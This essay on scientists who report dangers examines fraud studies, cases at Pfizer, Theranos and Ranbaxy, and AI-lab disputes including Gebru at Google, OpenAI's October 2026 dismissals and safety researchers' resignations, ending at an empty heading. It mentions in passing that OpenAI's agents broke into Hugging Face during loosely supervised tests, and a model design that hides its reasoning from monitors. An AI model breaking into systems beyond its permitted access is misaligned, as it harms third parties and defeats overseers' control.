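A scientist can talk to a lawyer in confidence before she tells anyone else, and several organisations help her find one. The AI Whistleblower Initiative puts AI staff in touch with legal and financial advisers, many of whom work for free, and offers staff grants towards their defence. Its Third Opinion service lets someone who isn't sure whether a result is alarming ask independent experts anonymously, without revealing confidential details. Checking first is useful because she could lose her job over a mistaken report and embarrass a company that had done nothing wrong.

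Psst, a non-profit founded in 2024, helps people in technology companies and government who have seen something troubling but don't want to come forward alone. They can leave an account in an encrypted online store called the Safe. Psst's lawyers can look for accounts that match and, if the people who left them agree, put those people in touch with each other or take a combined story to a regulator or journalist.

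The idea resembles what economists call an information escrow. Suppose two researchers at the same company each notice that managers removed a bad result from a safety report. Each thinks it might have been a mistake and doesn't want to accuse anyone over one report. If both leave an account with the lawyers, the lawyers can see a pattern that neither researcher could. The company would also find it harder to single out one researcher when there are two sources.

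The method works only if enough people use it. A scientist who is the only person to have seen a result may wait a long time for a match, and the model may go on sale before one arrives. A support group also can't change the law she works under. In Texas, its lawyer may have to tell her that her employer can dismiss her for her report, even though it is accurate and important.

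## How often does reporting work, and what does it cost the person who reports?

Nobody knows how often reporting a danger works, because researchers mostly hear about the reports that become public. They do know something about who exposes wrongdoing in companies and what happens to those people afterwards. Most of this evidence concerns fraud, which is illegal, so a scientist worried about a dangerous but legal product can expect less help than people who reported fraud got.

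### Who exposes corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 cases in which shareholders sued large American companies for fraud between 1996 and 2004. They left out weak lawsuits, such as those that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. For each case, they read about 800 news articles to find out who first brought the problem to light. These are alleged frauds, because the companies almost never admitted wrongdoing when they settled.

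Employees exposed 17% of the fraud cases, more than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%), whose job it was. Journalists and industry regulators exposed 13% each. Dyck and colleagues explain that employees come across fraud in the course of their work, while outside investigators have to go looking for it. But they point out that hardly any fraud can happen without several employees knowing. So in about five out of six cases, some employees probably knew about the fraud, but someone else exposed it.

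Financial rewards seem to have made employees more willing to report fraud. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a reward under the False Claims Act, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in all other industries. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that employees exposed more frauds after a 2002 law gave fraud whistleblowers legal protection. Their data covered only about two years under the law, so they could have missed a slow effect.

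The draft paper "Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" examines 27 cases in which an employee exposed the fraud. About ten of the employees hid their identity. (The draft gives both 37% and 45% for this share, but 37% fits its other figures.) Of the 17 or so whose names became public, 82% said the company had dismissed them, pushed them into resigning or greatly changed their duties. Many told reporters they wouldn't do it again. Journalists who broke a fraud story tended to do better in their careers than colleagues in similar posts. Auditors lost the client in half the cases where they exposed the fraud, but in only about 15% of the cases where somebody else did.

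### What happened to drug company whistleblowers

The best evidence on how reporting harms the person who reports comes from interviews. *Whistle-Blowers’ Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello, 2010) covers 17 False Claims Act cases that drug companies settled between 2001 and 2009 for a total of about $6.3 billion. The researchers identified 42 whistleblowers in these cases and interviewed 26, of whom 22 had worked for the company they accused.

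Eighteen of those 22 insiders had first tried to fix the problem within the company. Managers told twelve of them to follow orders and assured four others that the conduct was legal. Most of the insiders noticed the problem after joining the company or moving to a new post, which suggests that people who had been in their jobs longer had got used to it.

Eighteen insiders (82%) said the company had put pressure on them. Some had lost their jobs, and others said managers gave them harder sales territories, threatened to blame them for the fraud, or offered them money or promotion to keep quiet. The share in the fraud study was also 82%, but the match between these two small groups is a coincidence.

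The cases took 4.9 years on average. During that time, many of the whistleblowers secretly recorded colleagues or copied files for the government. At least eight were financially ruined or nearly so, six had serious family conflicts, and thirteen reported health problems caused by stress. Only two of the 22 insiders still worked in the drug industry afterwards. The four outsiders reported no such problems, and none of them changed jobs.

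All 26 received money. The median was $3 million after legal fees and taxes, and the amounts ranged from $100,000 to $42 million. Most thought this too little for what they had lost, but 22 still believed that what they had done was important.

Most of these cases concerned how companies priced and sold their drugs, so they provide limited evidence about scientists. *Strategies and Practices in Off-Label Marketing* examined a similar set of complaints and found that the 55 whistleblowers were 39 sales representatives, 11 sales or accounting managers and 5 outside doctors. None was a company scientist. A sales representative told to pay doctors can recognise the instruction as illegal, while a scientist often has to persuade people that an ambiguous result means danger.

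### The people these studies miss

Kesselheim's sample contains only people who won their cases. In *New England Journal of Medicine Strays* (2010), on the Drug and Device Law Blog, lawyers who defend drug companies complained that it didn't include "even an unsuccessful whistleblower". Kesselheim and colleagues admit this and suspect that people who lost had a worse time.

Studies of large settlements can leave out most of the people who report problems. Suppose 100 scientists report a problem to their managers. The managers fix 50 of the problems, and 40 of the scientists give up when nothing happens. The other ten go to a regulator, and three of them win large cases. A study of large settlements would include only those three. It would miss the 47 whose reports failed, which makes reporting look more successful than it is, and the 50 whose managers fixed the problem, which makes it look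 more painful than it is.

Surveys of ordinary employees help a little because they include cases that never became public. In the 2013 National Business Ethics Survey of private sector workers in the United States, 21% of those who had reported misconduct said they suffered retaliation, about a quarter of the share among known whistleblowers. Later surveys by the same organisation gave much higher figures, including 79% for 2020, probably in part because the survey changed. The retaliation rate for ordinary reports is therefore very uncertain.

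People who never report are the hardest to count. In *What Can We Learn from Medical Whistleblowers?*, Lenzer (2005) describes a research scientist at a large drug company who told her about its practices for about a year, but only anonymously, for fear of ruining his or her career. Dyck and colleagues reason that people who expect the worst punishment stay silent, so the average harm from speaking up must be greater than the harm they observed. This reasoning assumes that whistleblowers can foresee what will happen to them. Only six of the 26 people in the drug cases had set out to bring this kind of lawsuit, and many of the others had gone to a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work.

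In *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005) combined 26 earlier samples, with 18,781 people in total, to look for what predicts retaliation. Features of the workplace, such as whether a supervisor supports the person who reports, seemed to predict it better than that person's own characteristics. They also found that people's characteristics and circumstances were more closely related to whether they intended to report than to whether they actually did. A scientist who is sure she would speak up may therefore be wrong. She can learn more about her risk of retaliation from how her managers treated the last person who complained.

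### Becky McClain and Pfizer

Becky McClain, a molecular biologist at Pfizer's laboratories in Groton, Connecticut, served on a safety committee and complained about laboratory conditions. She said that in 2003 a colleague worked at her bench without proper containment, using an engineered lentivirus, the type of virus that includes HIV. She later had attacks of temporary paralysis and believed that the virus had caused them. Pfizer denied this.

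McClain complained to managers and then to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, which dismissed her complaint. She also wanted details of the virus so that doctors could look for it, but said Pfizer withheld this information as a trade secret. In 2005 the company fired her for not returning from medical leave.

She sued, and in April 2010 a federal jury awarded her $1.37 million because Pfizer had retaliated against her for raising safety concerns. She won under an unusual Connecticut law that protects private employees who speak about matters of public concern. The judge had dismissed her claim that the company's misconduct had made her ill, so the verdict didn't settle whether the virus had infected her. The verdict came about five years after she lost her job, and it did not require Pfizer to handle viruses differently.

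### Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung at Theranos

Theranos, a start-up in California, claimed it could run many medical tests on a few drops of blood. Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung joined in 2013, soon after university, and worked with its testing machine, the Edison. They saw it fail quality checks and saw colleagues discard results that didn't fit. Laboratories must also test samples that an outside body sends them to check their accuracy, and Shultz believed Theranos was cheating by testing these samples on other companies' machines.

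In March 2014 Shultz wrote to New York state's laboratory regulator under a false name and described the practice. An official confirmed that it broke the rules, but this didn't stop Theranos. The next month he emailed Elizabeth Holmes, the founder. Her deputy, Sunny Balwani, replied with insults, and Shultz resigned. Cheung left at about the same time. Shultz's grandfather, the former Secretary of State George Shultz, sat on the company's board and didn't believe him.

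Both later spoke to John Carreyrou, a reporter at the Wall Street Journal. Theranos worked out who his sources were and sent lawyers after them. Shultz refused to sign what the lawyers wanted, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on his defence.

In September 2015 Cheung wrote to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that certifies medical laboratories. Inspectors arrived within days. Carreyrou's first article appeared in October, and in January 2016 CMS reported that problems at Theranos's laboratory put patients in immediate danger. By July it had revoked the laboratory's certificate and banned Holmes from running a laboratory for two years. Theranos closed in 2018.

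The authorities took ten months to act on Cheung's complaint, but more than two years had passed since Shultz first wrote to a regulator, and patients had been receiving unreliable results throughout. Theranos eventually cancelled or corrected tens of thousands of them. In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the charges that concerned patients. (Another jury convicted Balwani on both.)

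### Dinesh Thakur at Ranbaxy

Ranbaxy, India's largest drug company, sold cheap copies of other firms' medicines around the world. In 2004 its new head of research, Rajinder Kumar, asked Dinesh Thakur, an engineer who managed research information, to check the data the company had sent to regulators. Thakur's team went through the products country by country and found that Ranbaxy had invented or falsified data for many of them. Kumar showed the findings to a committee of directors and left the company soon after. Thakur resigned in April 2005.

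That August he wrote to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) under a false name, and later gave it documents. FDA inspectors visited a Ranbaxy factory early in 2006, and in September 2008 the agency barred more than 30 of the company's drugs from the United States. But in 2011 the agency let Ranbaxy sell the first generic version of Lipitor, the bestselling cholesterol drug, from a different factory.

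Thakur had also brought a False Claims Act case in 2007. In May 2013, nearly eight years after his first message, Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies and the company paid $500 million. Thakur received about $48 million of it. Prosecutors didn't charge any executive.

A senior manager had asked Thakur to investigate, and he had a systematic record of what he found. Most employees lack these advantages, yet they weren't enough to resolve the problem inside the company. The FDA could use his record because the law already forbade the conduct it described.

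### Timnit Gebru and Google

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru co-led Google's research team on the ethics of AI. In 2020 she and several colleagues, including the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington, wrote a paper warning that large language models use a great deal of energy, learn prejudices from the internet and produce fluent text without understanding it. That November a Google manager told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of the Google staff.

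Gebru asked who had made the decision and why, and said that if Google didn't meet her conditions she would agree a date to leave. She also sent colleagues an email criticising the company's treatment of women and minority staff. On 2 December Google, citing the email, told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru says she never resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said she had submitted the paper for review too late and that it ignored relevant research.

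More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter supporting Gebru. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised a week later for the distrust her departure had caused, and Google promised clearer procedures for reviewing research. In February 2021 it dismissed Gebru's co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, who had been searching her own work messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. The company said Mitchell had moved confidential files outside its systems.

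Gebru wasn't reporting a crime, and no regulator had reason to intervene. The paper still came out in March 2021, because some of its authors didn't work for Google, and it became one of the best-known papers on language models. The dispute drew attention to the dangers Gebru had described but didn't give her a say in what Google did about them, and the company kept building language models.

### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

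Like Gebru, the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 were well known for their work on safety. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni were lead authors of a 2025 paper, written with people from several companies, on catching misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. Jasmine Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which the three wrote together, credits Wang with coining the term "pacing".

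The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of how the dismissals happened. In the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies should avoid designs that let models reason without writing their reasoning down. By August Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar one. Balesni said he had discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing the proposal with Greenblatt. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which Greenblatt worked on under contract to METR. The two exchanged messages on OpenAI's own system and on the encrypted app Signal.

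On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report confused. Within weeks the company began investigating the leak. Security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically.

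A week later OpenAI called all three into separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to 1 October.

### What each side says

OpenAI said on the day that the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. A research executive told staff on 7 October that the company doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. Two days later OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and repeated that the dismissals weren't about safety concerns or speaking out, as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported. It also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. It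 has not said publicly what information it says they mishandled.

The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say that the reasons they were given, which differed, were pretexts. Korbak says OpenAI told him it objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report, quotes Balesni as saying he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the company accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had once needed access for her work and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. In September, she says, she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself.

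All three say they received no written explanation. Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above the company's short-term interests. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. The order of events somewhat supports OpenAI, because the investigation began with a leak about a closely guarded design, not a safety complaint. An app that deletes messages would worry any company looking for a leak. OpenAI said that using Signal wasn't approved but wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security precaution throughout Silicon Valley.

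The three different reasons and OpenAI's silence about the details support the researchers' account. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on how to do good with one's career, thinks the reasons were so weak that they were probably pretexts. A company may have legal reasons for not publishing its evidence against former employees, but OpenAI could still have given each of them a written explanation.

Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule that colleagues broke every day, and managers may have been more willing to enforce it against their critics. A court would have to find out how OpenAI treated others who used Signal with outsiders but hadn't objected to its plans.

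OpenAI had faced a similar dispute before. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, finds it credible that OpenAI really fired him for taking security concerns to the board. The two disputes may show that OpenAI habitually punishes critics, or only that it is strict about secrets that rivals would pay a lot for.

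### What followed the dismissals

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. They asked the company to keep its promise to let outside auditors work inside it, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to support open discussion between its safety researchers and outsiders. They also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations, but Mowshowitz points out that it would have said so whether or not it meant it.

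Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October. They asked him to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information, and asked OpenAI to answer eleven sets of questions by 13 November, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They also complained that OpenAI's answer to an earlier letter had left out the warnings staff gave, months before the Hugging Face break-in, about loosely supervised tests. Democrats were in the minority in the House, so they couldn't force the company to answer.

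The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but on 16 November it signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators. Mowshowitz concludes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise in September to give evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can choose which of its staff Apollo Research speaks to, and may withhold information to protect its intellectual property.

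The agreement with Apollo also limits what an employee can achieve by talking to an evaluator. Apollo can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say that OpenAI refused to confirm it. An employee's warning will therefore rarely reach the public this way without other evidence.

Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable, since nobody knows which conduct led to the three losing their jobs. Anthropic has been clearer about what staff may share. In October it told them to share information with METR's evaluators except in certain categories, including the internal designs of its models.

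### What went with success

These cases are famous partly because they ended in court or in the newspapers, so we can't tell from them how often a well-prepared report fails. Comparing them still shows what the successful reports had that the others lacked.

| Case | Authority that could act | Main result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain, Pfizer | OSHA, which dismissed her complaint | $1.37 million for retaliation | About five years from her dismissal |
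| Shultz and Cheung, Theranos | CMS, which certified the laboratory | The laboratory lost its certificate | Ten months from Cheung's complaint |
| Thakur, Ranbaxy | FDA, which approved the drugs | Import ban, then guilty plea and $500 million | Three years to the ban, nearly eight to the plea |
| Gebru, Google | None | Google promised clearer procedures | Months |
| Balesni, Korbak and Wang, OpenAI | None that has to approve its models | OpenAI agreed with their recommendations, then gave evaluators less access than promised | Six weeks to the agreements |

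The clearest difference between reports that worked and reports that didn't is whether a regulator could stop the product. CMS could close the Theranos laboratory without proving intent to deceive patients, and the FDA could block imports of Ranbaxy's drugs years before prosecutors finished their case. OSHA had authority over Pfizer's laboratory but rejected McClain's complaint, so having a regulator isn't enough. AI companies in the United States don't need a licence to train or release a model, so a regulator can't respond to a report by withdrawing one, which would be the quickest remedy.

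In the Theranos and Ranbaxy cases, the companies had also broken specific rules on the accuracy of testing laboratories and the data behind drug approvals, so an inspector could compare what they did with what the rules required. Gebru's objections concerned energy use, prejudice and misleading text, and no rule set limits on these. Balesni's proposal on readable reasoning asked companies to accept a new rule, and persuading them to do that is harder than showing that they broke an existing one.

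Documents mattered because they let officials check a claim without trusting the person who made it. Thakur had a record of falsified data for each product, and Shultz could describe a testing method precisely enough for an official to say that it broke the rules. One of Kesselheim's interviewees advised others to have "200% certainty" about their facts before they act. But collecting evidence gives a company a reason to dismiss the person collecting it. Google accused Mitchell of taking files, and OpenAI accused its three researchers of mishandling information. A scientist should therefore ask a lawyer what she may copy, and who she may show it to, before she gathers anything.

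Allies helped most when they had power that the employer didn't control. Thakur's head of research couldn't persuade Ranbaxy's directors, and having a grandfather on the Theranos board didn't help Shultz. Cheung was a recent graduate with no influence inside Theranos, but an inspector could act on her letter, and a reporter was about to publish the same story. The OpenAI researchers had far more supporters, with 394 employees signing the petition that Wang's idea inspired. Colleagues can threaten to quit, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, but no such threat became public this time.

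## Should a worried scientist stay or leave?

Jacob Coxon trained large models for three years, first at OpenAI and from May 2026 at Anthropic, which he thought was more open about safety. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer, he took his worries to his managers and considered moving to a safety job. In September he resigned instead. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* quotes him as saying that "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly agreed with him about the danger but stayed. They disagreed less about the risk than about how working at such a company affects it.

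### Reasons to stay

A scientist inside the company sees models that nobody outside has seen. If she leaves, her knowledge quickly goes out of date because companies replace their best models every few months. She also gives up her part in decisions. When OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, it attributed the delay to concerns raised by its researchers, and someone who had already resigned could not have run the tests.

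If a worried scientist leaves, her employer will fill the post, perhaps with someone less careful. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks. He told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." By calling it an excuse, he suggested that it didn't console him much.

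80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, thinks safety and security jobs at frontier AI companies can be very useful for the right person, but it warns against jobs that mainly make models more capable. Wiblin, who hosts its podcast, wants staff to object loudly inside the company and sometimes to quit in public. He thinks executives take notice because they fear that their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire people.

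Employees who stay often cite competition. Coxon described the thinking at Anthropic as being that no rival will act as responsibly, so the company has the best chance of building very powerful AI safely if it gets there first. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, was less flattering, writing that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

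### Reasons to leave

A worried scientist's work may speed up the technology she fears, even if she works on safety. In 2017 researchers including Paul Christiano and Jan Leike developed a way to train AI systems on people's judgements of how the systems behaved, partly so that the systems would do what people wanted. Companies later used it to make chatbots pleasant and helpful, and the success of ChatGPT started a race to build more of them. In 2023 Christiano defended the work, arguing that companies would soon have found other ways to make models useful, and that holding the method back would have hidden how capable models were and made a later jump more sudden.

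The argument that somebody else would do the job also conflicts with the argument about bargaining power. Suppose a training project takes ten months with a particular researcher and eleven with the next-best candidate. Her joining brings the model forward by a month, and if she threatens to leave before the project starts, the company stands to lose the same month. A researcher who is easy to replace does little harm by joining, but her managers can ignore her. The harder she is to replace, the more influence she has and the more she speeds the company up, so the caution she wins has to outweigh the time she saves it.

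Companies also gain respectability by employing worried scientists. A safety team reassures customers and politicians, and helps recruit other worried researchers. In July 2024 Raymond Arnold, who works on the online forum LessWrong, urged 80,000 Hours to stop advertising OpenAI jobs, because he thought the company had shown it couldn't be trusted on safety. 80,000 Hours continued to list some of the company's safety and security jobs.

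Owning shares gives staff a financial reason to think well of their employer. A researcher with $2 million in unsold shares may be asked whether a model is safe enough to launch, when launching it may raise the value of those shares. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from the company's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but his public warning about both companies was unlikely to make those shares worth more.

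### Does the job change the person?

Co-optation happens when a critic joins an organisation and comes to adopt its aims. The sociologist Philip Selznick made the idea well known in 1949 with a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and promoted better farming. The agency won over local farming leaders by giving them a part in its programmes. Those leaders then changed the agency, steering its farm policy towards the interests of better-off farmers.

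Research on scientists who join companies covers their work more than their opinions. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) traced the careers of 60,701 AI researchers through papers published between 2000 and 2020. About 8% moved from academia to a company. They had about three times as many citations on average as those who stayed in academia, so companies were hiring the people universities most needed to keep.

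Jurowetzki and colleagues matched each researcher who moved to a company with one who didn't but who worked in the same field and had similar numbers of papers and citations. Those who moved at first rose about 8 percentage points above their matches in a yearly ranking by citations, but they lost 0.7 points of that lead each year, so it would disappear after about eleven years. The lead may shrink because companies direct researchers towards specialised work that matters less to outsiders, or because the researchers burn out. Secrecy would have the same effect, because nobody can cite a paper that the company holds back. The method also misses researchers who never published again after joining a company, and their work may have changed most.

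A company's effect on a scientist's research may not outlast the job. Blomfield (2023), in *Hiring for Knowledge or Skills*, found that stem cell scientists who moved from universities to companies took up new scientific concepts faster than before. They published about as much, and their work became no more applied. When they returned to a university, their range narrowed again. To check that the employer caused the difference, Blomfield used local economic conditions, which affect whether companies are hiring but should have little effect on a scientist's curiosity. The scientists seem to have worked on what their employer needed, since a change in their own interests should have partly lasted after they returned.

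Neither study measured beliefs. A direct test would be to ask researchers about the risks before they join a company and again years later. For now, there is some testimony from insiders. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, wrote when he left in 2024 that it is hard to be impartial about an organisation you work for, and that his own analysis had surely been biased to some degree. Marks, in contrast, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", although senior staff usually own the most shares.

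Both could be right, because a person can stay frightened and still adopt the company's aims if she concludes that the world is safest when her employer wins. Coxon told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China at Anthropic, and that this helped to justify pushing ahead. A survey of how worried staff are would not detect this kind of co-optation.

A scientist can write down, before she accepts a job, what would make her resign, because she will judge the company's behaviour less fairly once she has colleagues and shares there. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues, shows how easily a role affects judgement. Pairs of people read the same documents from a road accident lawsuit and tried to negotiate a settlement, one as the injured motorcyclist and the other as the driver. Of the pairs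 who learned their roles before reading, 28% failed to agree, compared with only 6% of those who learned them afterwards, apparently because the second group had read the evidence before they had a side.

### What departures do to those who stay

Suppose a company has 100 researchers, and 30 of them are worried about where the work is going. If ten of those 30 resign, the share of researchers who are worried falls from 30% to about 22% (20 of 90). After that, the share depends on whom the company hires and whether the departures change anyone's mind.

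| After ten worried researchers leave | Worried | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company doesn't replace them | 20 | 90 | 22% |
| It hires ten people, three of them worried | 23 | 100 | 23% |
| It hires ten people, none of them worried | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| It doesn't replace them, but seven colleagues become worried | 27 | 90 | 30% |

Ten resignations therefore make up for the loss of worried researchers, in this narrow sense, if they persuade seven of the 70 colleagues who weren't worried before. This could happen, but the ten who leave are probably the ones who spoke up most, as Hirschman's school parents were, and the seven newly worried colleagues may keep quiet. If a third of the worried researchers left every year and the company replaced them with people who weren't worried, the share of researchers who were worried would fall from 30% to 9% in three years.

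Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, estimated that August that about 30 people there had worked on the long-term safety of very capable AI, and that departures had left about 16. According to Fortune (2024), he also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks, and said communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what researchers could publish.

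Departures can also lead others to leave. Rosie Campbell, another OpenAI safety researcher, resigned later that year. She was troubled by how the culture had changed since important colleagues left, and thought she could do more from outside, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*.

### OpenAI in 2024

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was meant to find ways to control AI much more capable than people. Both resigned in May 2024. Sutskever said little against the company, but Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get enough computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also urged his remaining colleagues to act with the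 seriousness their work called for.

OpenAI had promised in 2023 to give the team 20% of its computing power. It dissolved the team within days of the resignations. Later that month the board set up a safety and security committee, and in September Altman left the committee, which made it more independent. Leike's post may have contributed to these changes, but OpenAI was also in trouble over its departure agreements the month he posted it.

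Brundage resigned in October and said that neither OpenAI nor the world was ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Obsolete's *End of an Era* reported that the company also closed his AGI Readiness team. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reported that in the same week Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher, accused the company of breaking copyright law when it trained its models. Publishers and authors were already suing over this, so his claim, at least, was one a court could decide. In January 2025 Steven Adler, who had left OpenAI's safety staff two months earlier, called the race to build AGI a very risky gamble.

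Because of these departures, the people who stayed lost their teams as well as their colleagues. But a team could also be disbanded when its leader stayed. Joshua Achiam, the researcher who had objected to the "Right to Warn" letter, stayed at OpenAI and led a new Mission Alignment team. OpenAI disbanded the team in February 2026, after 16 months, and made him "chief futurist", according to The Next Web.

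Many of those who left stayed in the industry. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks, and Sutskever started his own AI company. Anthropic exists because Dario Amodei and other OpenAI staff left in 2020 and 2021, partly over safety. Their exit, probably the most consequential in the field, created an employer that competes for researchers by offering more caution, but it also added another company to the race that Coxon complained about.

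### February 2026

On 9 February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic and planned to leave to study poetry, published a resignation letter saying that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but didn't say what the company had done, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Managers who wanted to satisfy him would therefore not have known what to change.

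Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned two days later over the company's decision to introduce advertising in ChatGPT. She wrote in the New York Times that people had told the chatbot things they would tell nobody else. OpenAI promised to label advertisements and to keep them from influencing answers, but she expected the income to create pressure to break those promises, as Tech Brew (2026) reported. Her objection was far more precise than Sharma's but had no more effect. OpenAI went ahead, probably because advertising was worth a great deal of money.

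### Jacob Coxon, September 2026

Coxon announced his resignation on X on 8 September, writing that both his employers were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than any person. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, but not fake. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but expected that pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners.

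His post drew more than 150 million views, about 25 times as many as Leike's. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that more senior people had given similar warnings since 2023 and asks what had changed. Hubinger's public reply was new. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years above 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Marks broadly agreed, and Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

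The public had also become more hostile to the industry. Polls showed majorities against new data centres from about March 2026, shortly after Sharma resigned. Lichtenberg adds a less flattering explanation, the availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so 150 million views don't show whether Coxon was right.

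Politicians responded within two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually opposes regulating AI, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the post with getting three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate behind the same legislation. On 5 October Coxon testified to New York's city council, as did Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that the council was considering giving whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay, and requiring outside approval for some systems before anyone uses them in the city. The companies agreed to send staff after the speaker's office warned that it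 could compel them.

The effect on the companies is harder to find. On the day Coxon posted, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model much more powerful than Astra on 28 August. Within a week, Amodei called for a slower pace, and in the autumn Anthropic postponed pretraining, the kind of work Coxon had done. But the summer's incidents had already given both companies a reason to slow down, and neither credited him.

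That autumn Anthropic also quietly showed congressional offices a draft federal law on AI safety, a step that a worried employee might have expected to prevent. Under the draft, Wiblin explains, the government could halt a model's training only if the Secretary of Commerce personally approved a detailed case and one federal court in Washington agreed that the risk was imminent. An order would expire after 45 days. States could no longer require companies to publish safety plans or have outsiders evaluate their models. The 150 million views hadn't altered the draft, but after the text leaked and people who had read it criticized it for a few days, Anthropic said it would revise the part about the states. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought this reply missed the main problem.

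### David Robinson, October 2026

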